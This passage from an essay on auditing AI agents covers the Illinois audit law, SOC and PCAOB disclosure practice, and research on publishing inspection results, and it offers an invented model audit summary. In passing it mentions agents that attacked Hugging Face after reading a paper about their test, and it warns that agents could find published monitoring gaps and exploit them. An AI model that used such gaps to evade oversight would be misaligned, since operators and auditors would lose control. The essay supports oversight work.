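Congress could override the act before the first audit. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase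 State* (2026) reported at the end of November that none of these measures was a statute. It described lawsuits over Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled, but none against the Illinois act.

The bill most relevant to the audits is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft by the same pair. The current bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, one of which is third-party auditing. The survival of the Illinois audit requirement could depend on whether it counts as new, since the state enacted it in 2026 but will not enforce it until 2028.

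In September, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce the act, joined a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate AI while preserving the states' ability to oversee the industry. His office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason to act.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed that federal law should instead set a minimum, leaving more protective state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the proposal's chances there. The Illinois audits would probably survive under such a law if it didn't require audits itself. If it did, someone would have to decide which audit requirement was more protective. That would be hard if the federal law had weaker publication rules than Illinois but entitled a regulator to read the full report.

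## What a public audit summary should disclose

Accountants have long had to decide how much of an examination to make public. Agent auditors can learn from two of their systems, which divide the results into a public part and a private part.

### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

A company that handles other firms' data, such as a payroll service, can hire accountants to examine its controls and report in more or less detail. In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system and asserts that its controls are sound, and the accountants give their opinion. If the report covers a period of time (Type 2), the accountants also describe their tests and the results, according to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). A SOC 3 report also contains the company's assertion and the accountants' opinion, but according to Schellman, an audit firm,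 its system description is shorter and it leaves out the tests and results.

Suppose the accountants check 25 changes to the list of people who can edit the invoice firm's logs, and find one that nobody approved. A SOC 2 report would show that exception. If the accountants considered it minor, they could still conclude that the controls worked in all material respects, and a reader of the SOC 3 report would see only that conclusion.

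SOC 2 reports are for customers, business partners, regulators and others who know the system well enough to interpret them. OpenAI, for example, offers its report to customers with an account on its trust site. Anyone may read a SOC 3 report, which Linford & Co's *SOC 3 Reports* describes as typically a marketing tool. The public therefore gets the report that is less useful for checking the accountants' work.

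Details that a summary omits can matter. METR has put its SOC 2 report on its website, although the accountants' terms restrict its use to people who know the system. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform METR uses to run its tests, but not developers' sandboxes, non-production accounts or Amazon's controls over the servers. The theft of METR's credential in March began on a researcher's personal cloud server, which does not appear to be part of that platform. Someone who knew only that METR had a SOC 2 report might have assumed it covered such servers.

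### Inspection reports on accounting firms

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, publishes only part of each inspection report. Part I describes faults in particular audits without naming the companies audited. The PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* explains that the board itself chose to leave out the names. Part II criticises the audit firm's quality controls, such as how it monitors its audits or decides whom to make a partner.

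According to the PCAOB's *Remediation*, the criticisms in Part II stay private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. This gives firms a good reason to fix the problems. But a firm that fixes a serious weakness in time never has to disclose it, so other firms cannot learn from it. Published criticisms can also be years old. In late 2025, the PCAOB released criticisms from several reports dated 2022.

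This year's PCAOB inspection results show how little outsiders can conclude from a published percentage. The main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), that share was 26% in the 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance of such an overall improvement occurring by chance.

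The firms may have become much better at auditing. The PCAOB may also have selected different kinds of audits, or its new board may have dropped findings after the firms objected. The article favors the explanation that the regulator became more lenient, but describes this as speculation because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. An auditor of AI agents could avoid this problem by stating how many findings changed after the operator saw the draft.

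### Evidence on the effects of publication

The effect of publishing an inspection report is usually hard to separate from the effect of the inspection itself. Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, could separate them because the PCAOB published its reports on foreign accounting firms an average of 863 days after inspecting them. Shroff compared these firms' clients outside the United States with similar companies in the same countries whose auditors the PCAOB had not inspected.

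The auditors' clients produced more reliable accounts after the inspections, but they did not borrow or invest more until the inspection reports were published. Their long-term debt then rose by 11.5%, from about 8% of assets to 8.9%, and their investment rose by 10.9%. Lenders apparently needed the published report before they trusted the better accounts. Shroff warns that the effects would probably differ in the United States, where regulation is stronger. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019), the published version of the study, found that companies raised extra capital worth 1.4% of their assets after their auditor received a clean report.

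Readers also need to know which agents a result concerns. Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, studied share prices around the dates when the PCAOB published its inspection reports. Some accounting firms have so few clients that investors can guess which company an inspection result concerns. Those companies' share prices rose after clean results and fell after poor ones, and they reacted more strongly when the information was recent. Prices did not react when investors could not link a result to a company. A summary that merged the results for all of an operator's agents might be similarly uninformative.

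Delayed publication can favour insiders. Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, found no sign that clients reacted when the PCAOB published Part II. Audit firms criticised for how they were managed had lost market share earlier, between the twelve-month deadline for fixing the problems and publication. Clients seem to have learned of the criticisms privately before they were made public.

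Publication can also harm the audit firms. Research by Lundstrom, Christensen and Newton links reports of deficiencies to more lawsuits against smaller auditors, though not against the Big Four, according to the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020). *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports*, a study of 158 published reports, found that the number of disclosed deficiencies affected smaller firms' decisions to leave the PCAOB's register. That may be welcome if the worst firms leave, but few firms audit AI agents, so departures could leave too few auditors.

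Evidence from workplace safety supports publicity. From 2009, the US safety regulator OSHA issued a press release when a company's penalty exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) isolated the effect of the press releases by comparing cases just above and just below the cutoff, which should otherwise be similar. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles.

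Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. The estimate combines two studies described in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. One found that after a press release, violations fell by about 30% across some 311 later inspections in the same industry within 31 miles, and an earlier one found that an inspection reduced violations at the same site by 48%. Companies improved only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand changes. Publishing an agent's failures may likewise achieve little if its customers cannot easily switch to another supplier.

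Evidence for simple public grades is weaker. An influential 2003 study by Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2018) used more than five times as much hospital data and found the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit the region before grading began, so illness there would probably have fallen anyway.

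Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stand by their result and say the decline is pronounced compared with central and northern California. That comparison alone does not resolve the problem, because an outbreak in southern California would distort it. A letter grade for agents would be easy to remember, but this dispute gives little reason to expect it to make agents safer.

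### The arguments over agent audits

Publishing an audit's details lets people check it even if they trust neither the operator nor the auditor. Wijk and colleagues published the size of the sample they used to test OpenAI's transcripts, so anyone can work out that one of their conclusions was slightly too strong. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, including enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. Diakopoulos adds that an audit with clear methods is harder for the audited company to dismiss.

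Other operators can also learn from published failures, which may be especially useful for agents because many firms run identical software. If a private audit found that a popular harness failed to record some tool calls, the audited firm would fix its logs, but every other user would still have the fault. Publicity can push operators to improve before anyone audits them, as it did for workplaces near those that OSHA named.

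However, a summary can also help people exploit a weakness that the operator has not fixed. If it revealed that the mail server could not distinguish the agent from an employee, a dishonest employee would know how to leak a file and blame the agent. Agents may read the summary too, just as the agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the paper describing their test. If the summary listed gaps in the operator's monitoring, the operator's agents could find the list through a web search, or it could end up in a later model's training data.

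Logs also contain trade secrets and personal data, and removing names does not always hide people's identities. If a summary includes an unapproved email sent to a newspaper at 10:14 on 6 March, colleagues could work out who was on duty.

Most agent audits are voluntary, so operators that expect a public summary to bring lawsuits or bad publicity may also refuse to be audited. A private audit that leads to repairs does more good than no audit. This argument is much weaker where the law requires an audit. Even in a voluntary system, Shroff's results suggest that publication can benefit companies by making others more willing to trust them.

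Finally, readers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad one. The PCAOB states in every report that the report is not an exhaustive rating of the firm, but Lundstrom found that "people don't really listen to that." The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* cites a survey in which 80% of investors agreed that performance figures without enough context were inadequate for judging a firm. The Center represents audit firms, which have an interest in that conclusion, but readers could still be misled. If an audit confirmed only that a firm's agent had approval for every email, the firm could advertise an "independently audited agent" even if the agent regularly deleted customers' files.

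That objection is a better argument for stating the scope clearly than for secrecy. The other objections mostly concern details such as a name or a setting that an attacker could exploit. Outsiders who want to check an audit mainly need to know what the claim was, who kept the records, how many actions the auditor examined and how many were missing. An auditor can usually publish this without revealing the sensitive details.

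### Delayed publication, regulators and hashes

Delaying publication is useful while a weakness is still open. The PCAOB's rule is a poor model because it keeps a weakness secret once the firm has fixed it, when publication is safest. An agent auditor could instead announce immediately that it has found a weakness, then publish the details after the repair or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. The deadline should fall within months, because operators change models and tools so often that a three-year-old finding would describe a system nobody uses. Publishing at the deadline carries some risk because the weakness may still be open, but without a deadline an operator could keep the details secret by never making the repair.

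Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board, its senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company wrote its own summary, the auditor would attest that it was fair, and an arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions.

A regulator should receive the full report even when the public does not, because it can enforce the law and notice excessive redactions. The public still needs an informative summary. The PCAOB, for example, has all the evidence behind its own inspections, yet outsiders cannot tell whether this year's results reflect better audits. The summary Brundage and colleagues describe would also need figures and a list of missing evidence before readers could judge the conclusions.

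The auditor can also publish a hash of the full report, as METR could for its November assessment, and a hash of the draft it sends to the operator. If the PCAOB had published hashes of its draft inspection reports, a congressional committee could now request the drafts, confirm that they were genuine and see which findings were missing from the final reports.

Both documents need a salt, a long random value added before hashing, because someone with a redacted copy could otherwise guess a missing name and check the guess against the hash. The auditor should reveal the salt only to people entitled to read the full text.

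### A model summary

The following summary is for an invented audit of the invoice firm's agent. The firm's policy requires a person to approve every attachment before the agent emails it to anyone outside the firm, and an approval is valid for 24 hours. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Item | Public summary |
|---|---|
| Parties | Example Invoicing Ltd runs the agent. Example Assurance LLP carried out the audit, and its lead auditor signed this summary. |
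| Claim and period | From 1 to 31 October 2026, a signed-in person approved every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm. Each approval named the recipient and the file. |
| Not covered | Emails without attachments, and everything the agent did apart from sending email. The firm changed the agent's model on 1 November, so these results may not apply to the current version. |
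| Records and their writers | Agent's log, written by the firm's harness. Approval log, written by a separate server that the firm's IT staff run. Delivery log, written by an outside email provider and sent directly to the auditor. |
| Completeness test | The delivery log contains 4,212 emails in scope or possibly in scope. The agent's log contains 4,203 of them and omits 9. The approval log has one gap, of 40 minutes on 14 October. The auditor did not test whether the agent could send email through another provider. |
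| Verdict on the claim | Contradicted. |
| Verdicts on the emails | 4,188 complied, 3 violated the policy and 21 were undecidable. For 18 of the 21, the approval may have been lost in the gap. A person may have sent the other 3 from the agent's account. |
| Incidents | One of the 3 unapproved emails sent 37 customers' invoices to the wrong client. The firm informed everyone affected within two days. The other 2 went to the right clients. |
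| Access refused or unavailable | The firm refused an interview with the contractor who maintains the harness. The model provider had already deleted its copies of the agent's calls. |
| Changes after the firm saw the draft | Two factual corrections. No verdict changed. |
| Redactions | In the copy for clients, the firm removed customers' names and the auditor removed the details of one unfixed weakness. Neither affects the verdicts. The auditor will publish the details after the repair, or on 1 March 2027 if that is earlier. |
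| Payment | The firm paid a fixed fee of $40,000, which did not depend on the result. This is 3% of the auditor's annual income. The auditor does no other work for the firm. |
| Hashes | Draft of 13 November: `51be…09fa`. Final report of 27 November: `8c21…e7d0`. An outside service timestamped both. |

A reader learns much more from the verdicts on individual emails than from the word "contradicted". At least 3 emails lacked approval, and if all 21 undecidable emails did too, the total would be 24. The share sent without approval is therefore between 0.07% and 0.57%. This range covers only emails in the delivery log, since the auditor did not check whether emails were sent by other routes. The 3 violations occurred well away from the gap in the approval log, so approvals lost in that gap could not explain them.

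Each item answers a question that a customer, journalist or regulator might reasonably ask.

| Item | Question it answers | What may be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and payment | Who did the work, and could they gain from a favourable result? | Names of junior staff |
| Claim, period and exclusions | Does the audit cover the action I care about? | Internal names of systems |
| Records and their writers | Could the operator have written all the evidence itself? | Server addresses and security settings |
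| Completeness test | How much might be missing? | Instructions for exploiting a gap |
| Verdicts | How often did the agent break the rule, and how much is unknown? | A breakdown that would identify a person |
| Incidents | Was anyone harmed, and do they know? | Names, exact times and unfixed weaknesses |
| Access refused or unavailable | What evidence did the auditor want but not get? | The names of the people concerned |
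| Changes after the draft | Did the operator influence the findings? | The correspondence |
| Redactions | Who removed what, and does it affect the result? | The removed text |
| Hashes | Is a copy I receive later the original? | The salts, until the reports are released |

The right-hand column never allows an operator to remove a whole item. For example, the firm may keep the contractor's name private, but it may not hide that it refused to let the auditor speak to the contractor.

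The summary should list the 21 undecidable emails separately and give the reasons. Operators will probably object most to the undecidable verdicts, because many of them result from poor records and not from anything the agent did. If the firm left these emails out, it could report that 4,188 of 4,191 complied, or 99.93%, but that percentage would look more reliable than it was, and the firm would benefit from having lost part of its approval log. Counting the emails as violations would be equally misleading.

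Most customers will not read even a one-page summary and will see only what the operator quotes from it, so the auditor should write the sentence that the operator may use in advertising. Here it could be: "In October 2026, 3 of 4,212 emails with attachments broke the approval policy, and 21 could not be checked."
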